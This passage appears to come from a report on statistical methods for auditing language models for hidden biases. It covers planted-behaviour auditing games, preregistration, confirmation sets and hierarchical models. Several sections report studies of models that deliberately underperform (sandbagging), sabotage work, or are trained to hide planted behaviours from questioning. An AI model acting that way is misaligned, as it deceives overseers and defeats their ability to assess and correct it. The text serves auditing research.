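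A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. Wrong guesses were not penalised, so a successful run could include nine of them. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would report a bias in a model that had none. The rates also include some lucky matches. If an agent always submitted the same ten common complaints about chatbots, such as flattery and self-promotion, and these matched 3 of the 14 behaviours, it would score 21% without examining any model. Running the agent on the original Llama model and scoring its guesses against the same 14 behaviours would show how much of the 35.5% success rate is due to luck.

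### What happens when some models are clean

Two other experiments included clean models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could detect *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities by performing badly on purpose. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and a second team had to classify them without knowing which were which. At first the auditors classified one of the five correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three benign models. After they were allowed to train the models further, they classified two correctly.

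Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave one human auditor five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of them sabotaged work for Anthropic, and two were benign. The auditor had two hours and the results of an automated agent that had produced about 2,100 test transcripts per model. The auditor identified all five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would achieve this 3% of the time, and picking three at random, knowing that there were three saboteurs, would achieve it 10% of the time.

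| Test | Altered models | Clean models | Auditors | Altered models identified | Clean models accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 1 | none | 4 human teams | by 3 of 4 teams | not measured |
| Anthropic, first agent | 1 | none | AI agent | in 13% of runs | not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | none | AI agent, 16 runs per model and tool | in 35.5% of runs (chat), 58.0% (best tool) | not measured |
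| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 2 | 3 | 1 human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Same, second phase | 2 | 3 | same team | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 1 person with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The two experiments are compatible because their models differed in difficulty. The saboteurs made no attempt to hide, while Taylor and colleagues let the first team design benign models that would look suspicious. One of these switched between languages while reasoning, and another overused double negatives. Three false accusations out of three show that auditors can be fooled, but they don't measure how often auditors would accuse an ordinary clean model.

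These tests used too few models to estimate an error rate reliably. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this about their ten models, five of which came from a practice game. In the study by Treutlein and colleagues, three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and no false accusations in two clean models are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78% (one-sided 95% bound). Even ten clean models without a false alarm would be compatible with a rate of up to 26%, because 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 clean models with no false alarms.

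Treutlein and colleagues also found that averages can hide a rare behaviour. Without the human auditor, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the other two's sabotage in individual transcripts, but their average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models, which also misbehaved in various ways. A bias that affects only a few kinds of loan application could likewise disappear from an overall approval rate.

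### Where a signal becomes detectable

Training 59 clean models is expensive, but auditors can test some methods on data they know contains no signal, or a signal of known strength. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* does this for *linear probes*, simple classifiers that try to predict from a model's internal activity which of two groups a text mentions. The researchers wrote sentences about, for example, a Christian or a Muslim colleague and mixed them with neutral sentences that had random labels. This let them set the share of texts that carried information about the group.

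Probes for gender, race, religion and age were run on six open models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B. When every text mentioned a group, the area under the ROC curve was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of the texts did, in a set of 300, the area fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The models were the same in both tests, so an auditor who used only one mixture of texts could have called a model saturated with group information or only moderately affected, depending on the mixture.

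A short calculation explains the fall. Take two random texts, one labelled with each group. A probe that separates marked texts perfectly will rank them correctly if at least one is marked, and will guess if both are neutral. If a is the share of marked texts, both are neutral with probability (1 − a)², so the probability of a correct ranking is

area = 1 − (1 − a)²/2

When the share of marked texts is 30%, the formula gives an area of 0.755, slightly above the measured values because real probes are imperfect. With n texts and no signal, the area varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 1/√(3n). Together, the two formulas give the smallest share of marked texts that a one-sided 5% test can detect.

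| Texts | Share needed for 50% power | Share needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16% |
| 300 | 6% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 5% |

Halving the detectable share takes roughly four times as many texts, just as halving the detectable bias does in a counterfactual audit. The researchers want auditors to report null results below the line in the table as underpowered. That line is optimistic because it assumes an ideal probe. In simulations with weaker signals of known strength, real probes needed a share 2 to 2.5 times as large as the theory predicted for 50% power. Auditors should therefore treat null results somewhat above the line as underpowered too. A positive result shows that the model represents the group, not that the group affects its decisions.

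The researchers also replaced the models' internal activity with pure noise, so that every detection was a false alarm, and ran the whole procedure again up to 1,000 times per setting. An earlier version of their test had treated five analyses of the same texts as independent, and its false-alarm rate was 22% to 37% instead of 5%. After they made the standard error 40% larger than the textbook value for a single analysis, the rate was 2% to 4% in all the settings they relied on. They could not have found this mistake from results on real models, because they would not have known which detections were false.

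### How planted biases differ from natural ones

A detection rate for planted behaviours applies to natural biases only if the two are about equally hard to find. Anthropic and Sheshadri et al. both warn that the difficulty may differ.

Planted decision biases differ most clearly in size from those found in real audits. The biases reported in real audits are mostly a few percentage points, while researchers usually plant behaviours strong enough to be sure they are there. Artificial test texts can also exaggerate a signal. In the probe study, using a language model to paraphrase the template sentences reduced the measured separation between the groups by about half or more in most cases.

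Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planted behaviours may also be easier to find than those that developed gradually over the whole of training, because brief additional training changes a small and readable part of a model. The method in *Diff Mining* uses this by comparing the model's output scores before and after the additional training. On the Marks model, it picked out words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the 52 claims. An auditor looking for a bias from a model's original training has no earlier, unbiased version to compare it with.

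A narrow behaviour can be harder to find through conversation because it appears only in the right context. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic, which is a bias in the sense used here, with the user's employer as the attribute. The auditing agent rarely found it through ordinary chat. Counterfactual pairs that changed the employer would probably expose it quickly, if the auditor thought to vary the employer.

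Planted biases are harder to find when the model is trained to conceal them. A commercial model that prefers formal loan applications leaves that preference out of its explanations, but nobody is known to have trained it to deny the preference. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the weaker method of training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models trained with conversations and the stronger method. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The success rate in such a test therefore depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour, and is more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how many natural biases an audit will find.

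### Building a better test

An auditor can test the statistical part of an audit without training any model, by planting biases in recorded decisions. For example, an audit might have 1,000 counterfactual pairs for formal tone, of which 100 are discordant. Randomly swapping the two versions of each application, as in the maxT method, removes any real effect of tone and leaves about 50 flips in each direction. Reversing 15 of the flips that favour the casual version then gives a split of about 65 to 35, which is a 3-point bias. Reversing 5 instead gives a 1-point bias, and reversing 25 gives a 5-point bias.

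The lender's auditor could plant biases of several sizes in ten of the 200 attributes, apply only the random swaps to the other 190, and run the full analysis thousands of times. The auditor could then measure the miss rate for each size of bias and the false-alarm rate, including any effect of early stopping or overlapping attributes. This test would not detect a badly edited application, an attribute that nobody proposed or a biased judge model.

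Testing those steps requires altered models with biases ranging from about 1 to 10 points, so that the auditor can see where detection begins to fail. The clean models should get the same amount of additional training on harmless material, or auditors could succeed just by detecting the extra training. A clean model lacks the planted bias but may still have natural ones. Even the "neutral" sentences in the probe study carried gender stereotypes about occupations that the probes could detect. A report of some other bias in a clean model therefore needs to be checked on fresh data before it counts as a false alarm.

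The auditors should not know which models are altered or how many there are. If every model has a bias, an auditor can always report one without being penalized. Estimating a detection rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 60 independently altered models for each size of bias, and these should not include any models that were used to develop the audit.

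## Preregistration and confirmation on fresh data

An auditor who picks the analysis after seeing the answers, like the one who tested only the business loans, is more likely to report a false finding, even from a single test. A *preregistration*, a practice that began with clinical trials, is meant to prevent this. Before collecting any answers, the auditor writes down the hypotheses, design and planned analysis, and deposits them in a repository that records the date. According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), researchers then follow the plan as closely as they can and report every departure from it. In a *registered report*, a journal also reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results.

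### What the plan has to fix

If the plan leaves a choice open, an auditor can still make it after seeing the results. The table shows what the lender's auditor could have registered for formal tone.

| Choice | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Attribute | formal or casual tone, with both texts of every pair attached |
| Test items | 2,110 home loans and 2,110 business loans, drawn at random from last year's applications |
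| Wording | the lender's own prompt, unchanged |
| Model version | one dated release, at the lender's temperature setting |
| Number of answers | one to each version |
| Exclusions | none; a refusal to decide counts as a rejection |
| Test | McNemar's test, mid-p version, two-sided |
| Family of tests | home loans and business loans, each at the 2.5% level |
| Smallest effect of interest | 3 percentage points |
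| Stopping rule | no test until all the answers are in |

The other entries determine the number of loans. Testing at the 2.5% level changes 1.96 in the sample-size formula to 2.24. If 20% of pairs are discordant, detecting a 3-point bias with 80% power then takes about 2,110 pairs of each loan type. The auditor may still report that tone matters only for business loans, but the chance of a false alarm in either group is at most 5%. An auditor who wants to check the results early would instead register the alpha-spending function and the planned total.

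Vague plans protect much less. If this auditor had to classify letters and the plan left open only how to treat refusals and who reads the letters, with three options for each, the auditor could still choose among nine analyses.

Preregistration does not fix a bad design. An audit with only 200 pairs will miss most 3-point biases whether or not anyone registered it. If the formal versions are also longer than the casual ones, an auditor who follows the plan will still report an effect of length as an effect of tone. Registering a plan also doesn't guarantee that anyone follows it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, studied how well early preregistered studies in psychology followed their plans. They point out that departing from a plan can be sensible, but that researchers have to disclose it because many readers will never open the plan.

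### Positive results with and without registration

Heart research offers some evidence that registration changes results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered beforehand, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) found a benefit.

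Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to present one of those measures as the main outcome, the later share of positive results could have been close to the earlier one.

But in this sample, the registered trials are exactly the later ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Standard care improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute took a larger part in running its trials. By a rough count from the paper's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a marker such as artery width or blood pressure as the main outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This change in outcomes doesn't explain the whole drop, because among the trials that counted deaths or clinical events, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards. Some trials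 may also have registered years after they started, since 18 of the 25 later ones began before 2000 and the paper records only that they registered before publication. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology articles and 71 registered reports. The results were positive in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Part of this gap probably comes from publication bias, because journals accept registered reports before the results exist, while ordinary studies that find nothing often stay unpublished. Researchers may also prefer registered reports for replications and for hypotheses they doubt. Publication bias is a smaller problem in the heart trials, because 88% of them were published.

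The two comparisons make it likely that freedom to choose the analysis produces many positive results, though neither shows how many it produces in bias audits. This freedom may instead reduce positive results when developers audit their own models, because they usually hope to find no bias. Preregistration should therefore make such audits report more biases.

### Plans in machine learning

Preregistration was still rare in language processing in 2021, when van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer's *Preregistering NLP research* listed questions that a plan should answer for different kinds of study and argued for registered reports. Because many modelling decisions depend on the data, *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) divides the preregistration form into two parts. Researchers describe the problem and the goal before they build anything. After training and validating the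 model, but before using the test data, they register its final details and report any changes to their first answers. An auditor can likewise register the question and the list of attributes first, and the exact confirmatory tests after the search.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations in general. Evaluators preregister after the third phase and must explain every deviation in a final report. In the fifth phase, they explore the data and may adjust the analysis plan before they run the planned analysis. If they report the change, readers can see it, but the p-value no longer has its stated false-alarm rate. An auditor who follows this protocol should therefore explore only the search data.

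A registered plan can help readers even when researchers depart from it. *IatroBench* (2026) tested whether language models leave out medical information that a patient needs. Its plan excluded pilot data from the main analysis, but 540 of the 785 scores from one kind of assessment came from a pilot. The plan also excluded empty replies and averaged the scores within each scenario, but the actual analysis treated each reply separately and gave GPT-5.2's empty replies an omission score of 4. One hypothesis was that each of six models would score above a set threshold. Under the registered analysis, five models did and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). The paper lists all of this in a table of deviations, so readers can see that the result for GPT-5.2 depends on the treatment of empty replies.

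*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* was not preregistered, as the researchers acknowledge. They wrote the first study's two hypotheses in their present form after they knew the results, and they ask readers to treat its analyses as exploratory. For the second study, they put the list of models, the sample sizes and the analysis script under version control before data collection finished, but they looked at interim output while testing the script. Such a record shows every later change to the code, but it gives less protection than a plan fixed before the first answer is collected.

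*Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of published AI evaluations, reports that its preregistered plan was time-stamped before the manuscript went online, but this does not by itself establish that the plan came before the data. *Qistas* (2026) provides a preregistered protocol for fairness testing that is meant to be portable between settings.

### Searching first and confirming later

Auditors can preregister their tests even when they don't know in advance which biases they will find, provided they separate the search from the test. The auditor searches one set of applications freely, writes down the most promising patterns, and tests only those on a confirmation set that played no part in the search. The auditor doesn't need to correct the search for multiple testing because its results are only hypotheses.

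Splitting the work also reduces the number of model decisions. Testing all 200 loan attributes once, with a full Bonferroni correction and 80% power, takes about 4,500 pairs per attribute, or 900,000 in total. Suppose the auditor instead screens every attribute at the ordinary 5% level with 90% power for a 3-point bias. That takes

(1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.20/0.03² ≈ 2,330

pairs per attribute, or about 467,000. On average, 9 of the 10 real biases and 9.5 of the 190 harmless attributes pass. The second stage has to correct only for these 18 or so survivors, which gives a cut-off of about 0.0027, or 3.0 standard errors. For 90% power, each survivor then needs

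(3.0 + 1.28)² × 0.20/0.03² ≈ 4,070

new pairs, about 75,000 in all. The total is about 540,000 pairs, 40% fewer than before. A real bias has to pass both stages, which use different applications, so the joint power is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

| Design | Pairs in the search | Pairs in the confirmation | Total | Power for a 3-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, full correction | 900,000 | none | 900,000 | 80% |
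| Screen at 5%, retest about 18 | 467,000 | 75,000 | 540,000 | 81% |
| Screen at 10%, retest about 28 | 381,000 | 121,000 | 500,000 | 81% |

Only the second stage guarantees the limit on false alarms. The chance that any of the 9.5 harmless survivors passes it is about 2.5%. The auditor does not know in advance how many attributes will survive, so the plan should set a rule for the significance threshold, such as 5% divided by the number of survivors. If the plan also commits the auditor to the direction of each bias found in the search, a one-sided test needs about 3,670 new pairs per attribute instead of 4,070.

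The two-stage audit needs fewer model decisions but more applications. The one-stage audit can use the same 4,500 applications for every attribute, while the two-stage audit needs 2,330 for the search and another 4,070 for the confirmation. If the lender can supply only 4,500, splitting them in half reduces the joint power to about 51%. An auditor with few applications and a fixed list of attributes does better to test everything once with a full correction. An auditor who also wants to add new attributes or subgroups during the audit has to hold back some applications, because a correction can't account for unlisted tests.

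Fresh data also remove the exaggeration that comes from selecting significant results. Estimates from new pairs are right on average, provided the auditor reports them for every candidate bias that passed the first test, including those that fail the second.

### How a confirmation set is used up

These benefits last only while the confirmation set does not influence the questions. Suppose formal tone has no effect and fails the second test. The auditor then breaks the confirmation results down by region and finds that most flips favour formal tone in 10 of 20 regions, as expected by chance. If the auditor then decides that tone matters in those ten regions and tests them together on the same pairs, the result will average about 2.5 standard errors from zero, with a p-value near 0.01.

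Correcting for the number of tests run does not solve this. With 100 regions, the same procedure gives an average of more than 5 standard errors, while a Bonferroni correction for all 101 tests sets the cut-off at about 3.5. The correction is far too weak because the auditor used the data to choose one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of regions but counted only the tests run.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call a set kept back in this way a *holdout* and offer a method for using it repeatedly. The auditor never sees the confirmation data directly, but sends each question to a program that computes the answer on both the search data and the confirmation data. If the two answers agree to within a threshold that includes a little random noise, the program returns the search answer, and the auditor learns almost nothing about the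 confirmation set. If they disagree, it returns the confirmation answer with noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. The auditor can no longer use the confirmation set once the budget runs out.

In the example, the auditor would have to choose the ten regions from the search data. The program would find a clear effect in that data and almost none in the confirmation data, so it would return a value near zero and deduct one unit from the auditor's budget. Questions whose answers agree on both sets use none of the budget, so an auditor can ask very many of them. The program's use of noise builds on *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which uses *differential privacy*, a technique that limits how much any one item can change an answer.

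Dwork and colleagues also show that an auditor can get a guarantee by limiting how much information the holdout reveals. Suppose it returns only "pass" or "fail", and the auditor runs ten tests, choosing each in light of the earlier results. There are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 tests the auditor could reach, so a Bonferroni correction for 1,023 tests covers them all. The cut-off is then about 4.1 standard errors, and 80% power requires about three times as many pairs as a single test at the 5% level.

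For most audits of language models, creating new applications is cheaper than using either method. The reusable holdout makes more sense when experts have to write each case, or when a regulator keeps one sealed set and many developers want to test against it.

### New applications from the same templates

Fresh applications guard against an unlucky sample and randomness in the model's answers, but not against faults that the old and new pairs share. If formal tone raises approvals by 3 points only under the auditor's own prompt, new applications tested with that prompt will still confirm the bias 90% of the time, because that is the power the auditor planned for.

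The text of the pairs can cause the same problem. If a language model made the formal versions more persuasive, it will do so again in the next 4,070 pairs. An independent confirmation therefore needs new applications, new prompt wordings, and a different writer or method for producing the pairs.

Testing on new wordings need not reduce power much. If the bias has a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, spreading the 4,070 pairs over 40 new prompts gives a standard error of √(2²/40 + 0.70²), or 0.77 points, compared with 0.70 for a single prompt. The power to confirm an average bias of 3 points falls from 90% to roughly 80%.

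AI 800-3, a publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction for benchmarks. According to the trade news site Executive Gov, it separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of items from its accuracy on the wider population of similar items, and notes that the two need different calculations. New items from the old templates come from a much narrower population than the one most audit reports describe.

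### Models that change and plans that leak

A developer may replace the model between the search and the confirmation. If a bias then fails the second test, the auditor cannot tell whether the original finding was false or the developer has removed the bias. The simplest precaution is to run both stages within days of each other on one dated release, or to use a model whose weights the auditor holds. Rerunning the search pairs on the new version can reveal only a large change. With 2,330 pairs and the noise in the earlier example, where 15% of same-prompt pairs were discordant, the smallest detectable change in the bias is about 3.2 points.

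A change of model can also be useful. Another remedy, named in the title of *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), is to register a test for a model that has not come out yet, because nobody can have tried out analyses on it. This is especially important for language models, since an auditor can collect all the answers from a released model in an afternoon, choose the best analysis and register it as the "plan" the next day. A bias that appears again in the next model is also better evidence of a lasting problem than one found twice in the same release. If the bias does not reappear, the result is harder to interpret, and the auditor should report it as a result about the new model only.

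A developer who reads a published plan could train the model to remove bias on the attributes the auditor will test and leave similar biases in place. Carro and colleagues note that researchers can deposit a plan in a time-stamped repository and keep it hidden until they release it, or share it only with a trusted third party. An auditor can also publish a *hash*, a short string that a standard program computes from the file. Changing one letter of the plan would change the hash, so anyone can later check that the released plan is the original. The file should include some random text, or the developer could guess likely plans and compare their hashes with the published one.

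If plans are kept secret, an auditor could seal twenty and release only the one that fits the results. Having a repository or third party record how many plans each auditor deposits would prevent this. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from criticizing a plan before the audit, unless a reviewer sees it in confidence.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see the prompts an auditor sends during the search, even if the plan is sealed. It may work out what the auditor will send next, so this is another reason to confirm quickly on a dated release. Independent bodies can keep the test data themselves. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST began such a scheme in July 2026, testing models on data sets that developers cannot use for training. Its first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, not bias.

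### What NIST asks evaluators to state in advance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2) is voluntary guidance on evaluating language models with automated benchmark tests. NIST released the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and asked for comments by 31 March. That draft still appears to be the only version. The NIST centre that wrote it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

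*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft asks evaluators to begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results. They should also record what each benchmark measures, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft lists the number of trials per test item as an evaluation setting, mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the format of the prompt. The comment calls for repeated runs and reworded prompts to become a basic requirement.

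In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on the NIST draft. Under this guidance, outside evaluators should define the purpose of a test and the quantity it measures before they run it. They should also do a power analysis and use a varied set of items, so that quirks the items share do not drive the result. If they refine their prompts or scoring rules along the way, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

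This covers only part of a preregistration. Neither NIST's announcement nor the Network's chapters on objectives and protocol design mention a time-stamped plan, a family of tests or a stopping rule. Most bias audits also fall outside the Network's guidance, which excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A regulator who wants audits with a known false-alarm rate would have to require those three items separately.

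## Hierarchical models that estimate many biases together

With preregistration or a confirmation set, the auditor still judges each attribute only by its own data. A *hierarchical model*, or multilevel model, estimates all 200 loan biases in one calculation, so the auditor can use the whole set to judge each one. A noisy estimate of 5 points is probably mostly luck if nearly all the other attributes have effects close to zero, but it is more believable if effects of 5 points are common.

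### One regression for 200 attributes

*Logistic regression* predicts the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of terms. Suppose language model k decides on application i, edited for attribute a and presented in prompt wording w. The auditor could write

log-odds of approval = α + u_i + v_w + m_k + x × (β_a + b_ai + c_aw + g_ak)

where x is +½ for the version with the attribute, such as formal tone, and −½ for the other version.

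| Term | Meaning | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| α | overall tendency to approve | a single number |
| u_i | strength of the application | normal, mean 0 |
| v_w | leniency that the wording produces | normal, mean 0 |
| m_k | leniency of the language model | normal, mean 0 |
| β_a | average bias that the attribute causes | normal, mean μ, standard deviation τ |
| b_ai, c_aw, g_ak | departures from that average in one application, wording or language model | normal, mean 0 |

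The terms with distributions are *random effects*, and the auditor estimates the spread of each kind from the data. A regression that includes them is a *mixed model*. The terms u, v and m are the same for both versions of an application, so they largely cancel in a counterfactual pair, but c_aw, the variation in bias between wordings, does not. An auditor who includes v_w but omits c_aw allows for some prompts being stricter than others, but not for tone mattering more in some prompts, so the intervals are too narrow.

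The common distribution of the β_a replaces the 200 separate tests. If τ were infinite, each attribute would keep its own estimate, as in separate tests, and if τ were zero, all attributes would have the same bias. Estimating τ from the data gives a compromise called *partial pooling*.

The common mean μ makes sense only if the attributes have comparable directions, as with ten ways of marking an applicant as female. For a mixed list of attributes such as formal tone and religion, the auditor decides arbitrarily which version of each counts as positive, so it is better to set μ to zero.

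The results also need converting from log-odds to percentage points. A β of 0.12 raises approvals by 3 points when the model approves half of all applications, but by only about 1 point when it approves 90%.

### How far an estimate moves

The effect of pooling is easiest to calculate in percentage points. Suppose an attribute's own pairs give an estimate y with standard error s, and the true biases follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The auditor then has two pieces of information about the bias, one with variance s² and one with variance τ². The best combination weights each by the inverse of its variance:

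pooled estimate = (y/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²) = μ + B × (y − μ), where B = τ²/(τ² + s²)

B is the weight on the attribute's own data. The pull towards the mean is called *shrinkage*, and the standard deviation of the result is s × √B. In Bayesian terms, the pooled estimate and its standard deviation describe the *posterior distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible bias after the auditor has seen the data. With a mean of zero and a spread of 1 point between attributes, two estimates of 5 points fare very differently:

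| Estimate | Standard error | Weight B | Pooled estimate | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.8 to 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.45 | 3.1 to 4.9 |

A separate test would call both estimates significant. After pooling, the interval for the first includes zero.

If the assumed distribution of true biases is right, the auditor can pick out the largest estimates without distorting them. When true biases have this spread, attributes with an estimate of 5 points and a standard error of 2 have an average true bias of 1 point. That average is the same whether the auditor chose the attribute in advance or because it had the largest estimate.

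Pooling can also lead an auditor to report a bias for a variant whose own data hardly show one. Suppose the biases for the ten ways of marking an applicant as female average 3 points, with a spread of 1 point, and one variant has an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 2. Its pooled estimate is 2.5, with an interval from about 0.7 to 4.3. Reporting this bias is reasonable if the variants measure the same thing, but the report should make clear that the evidence comes mainly from the other nine.

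### Why some statisticians drop the corrections

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a hierarchical model makes corrections for multiple tests largely unnecessary. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false alarms than about estimates with the wrong sign or a badly wrong size. A Bonferroni correction widens the intervals but doesn't change the estimates, so it doesn't reduce exaggeration. Partial pooling pulls the estimates toward each other, most strongly when the differences between them look like noise.

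Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on coaching for the SAT, a US college admission test, in eight schools. The estimated gains ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. There was little evidence that the true effects differed between schools, so the hierarchical model shrank the highest estimate from 28 to 11. They also ran 1,000 simulations with similar standard errors, in which the true effects varied between schools with a standard deviation of 5 points, and compared every pair of schools.

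| Result | Separate estimates, no correction | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Of these, with the correct sign | 63% | 89% |
| Simulations with at least one significant comparison | 47% | 5% |

When they doubled the spread between schools, 12% of the separate comparisons and 3% of the pooled ones were significant. Of those significant results, 86% of the separate comparisons and 96% of the pooled ones had the correct sign. The hierarchical model is therefore more reliable partly because it supports fewer claims. However, it can support more claims than a correction does. When Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores across US states, where the real differences are large, their model separated more pairs of states than a false discovery rate correction did.

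They acknowledge limits to the argument. The effects have to be *exchangeable*, meaning that nobody has reason beforehand to expect one to be larger than another. They also accept that effects of exactly zero make sense in genetics, and that a correction may be reasonable when the null hypothesis is nearly true. One of their examples is the claim that attractive parents have more daughters. Real differences in sex ratios are usually below 1 percentage point, and the researcher could have made about 20 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for those comparisons would lower the cut-off to 0.0025, so the reported p-value of 0.015 would not have been significant.

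A search for hidden biases probably resembles that example more than the comparison of states. Almost any edit to a prompt will change a language model's answer probabilities slightly, so few effects are exactly zero. But if 190 of 200 effects are negligible and ten are several points, a single normal distribution fits them poorly.

### One large bias among many small ones

Suppose only one of the 200 attributes matters. It raises approvals by 6 points, and every estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The variance of the true biases is then about 6²/200, or 0.18, so B is 0.18/1.18, or 0.15. An estimate of 6 points, which would be significant on any ordinary test, shrinks to 0.9 points, with an interval from about 0.2 to 1.7. The auditor would still report a bias, but at less than a sixth of its true size.

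One solution is a common distribution with heavier tails, which allows for an occasional large effect. With a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, a large estimate y with standard error s shrinks by only about 2s²/y, so 6 points would become about 5.7, while small estimates could still shrink strongly. Gelman and colleagues mention such a distribution for the study of attractive parents, where it gave only a 58% probability that the effect was positive.

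Another solution is to assume two groups of attributes, one with no effect and one with real effects. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) applies this to genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes at once. If p₀ is the share of attributes with no effect, f₀(z) the density of their test statistics and f(z) the density of all the test statistics, then

local false discovery rate = p₀ × f₀(z) / f(z)

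This is the probability that an attribute with test statistic z has no effect. It applies to each finding separately, unlike the rate that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits, so a borderline result is not averaged with strong ones. The researcher estimates the densities from all the tests together, an approach known as *empirical Bayes*.

The table compares the two assumptions for the lender's audit, with a standard error of 1 point. In the two-group calculation, 95% of attributes have no effect and the rest have biases with a standard deviation of 3 points. The single normal distribution has the same overall variance.

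| Estimate (points) | Pooled, single normal | Pooled, two groups | Local false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 51% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 0.1% |

The single normal distribution shrinks small estimates too little and large ones too much, but the choice hardly affects which biases the auditor reports. Under that distribution, the 95% interval excludes zero when the estimate is above 3.5 points. The local false discovery rate falls below 20% at about the same estimate, and the Bonferroni cut-off is 3.7 points. With 1,000 pairs per attribute, each method would find about three of the ten real 3-point biases, so a hierarchical model improves the estimates of size but does not make up for too few applications.

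### The missing guarantee

A Bonferroni correction limits the chance of a false alarm whatever the true biases are. A hierarchical model doesn't guarantee such a limit, because its probabilities are correct only if the common distribution it assumes is correct. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), an overview of methods for comparing versions of a product, classifies one hierarchical method as providing shrinkage without a limit on false positives. For calibrated control of the false discovery rate, it requires at least 200 past tests from the same program.

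Uncertainty about the common distribution can greatly change a conclusion. An earlier analysis of an experiment with fictitious job applications in Mexico City estimated that an employer who called back one woman and no men had at least a 74% chance of discriminating against men. Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh (2025), in *Reasonable uncertainty*, recalculated this figure by searching all the distributions of callback rates that fitted the data reasonably well. The 95% lower bound fell to 2%. For employers who called back four women and no men, the earlier estimate was at least 97%, and the new bound was 88%. The data about each of these employers were much stronger, so the assumed distribution mattered less.

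Supporters of pooling reply that a guarantee is of little use if its conditions do not hold. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) argues that an approximate error rate that researchers achieve is better than an exact one that does not apply. In its example with no true effects, shrinkage reduced every estimate to zero. In another, four of the five true effects remained clearly visible.

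Simulation can settle part of this dispute for a particular audit. The auditor can plant biases in the recorded decisions, as for separate tests, and count how often the hierarchical model produces a false finding. The error rate applies only to the patterns of bias that the auditor simulated, so the simulations should cover cases with no bias, one large bias and many small biases.

### HiBayES and NIST AI 800-3

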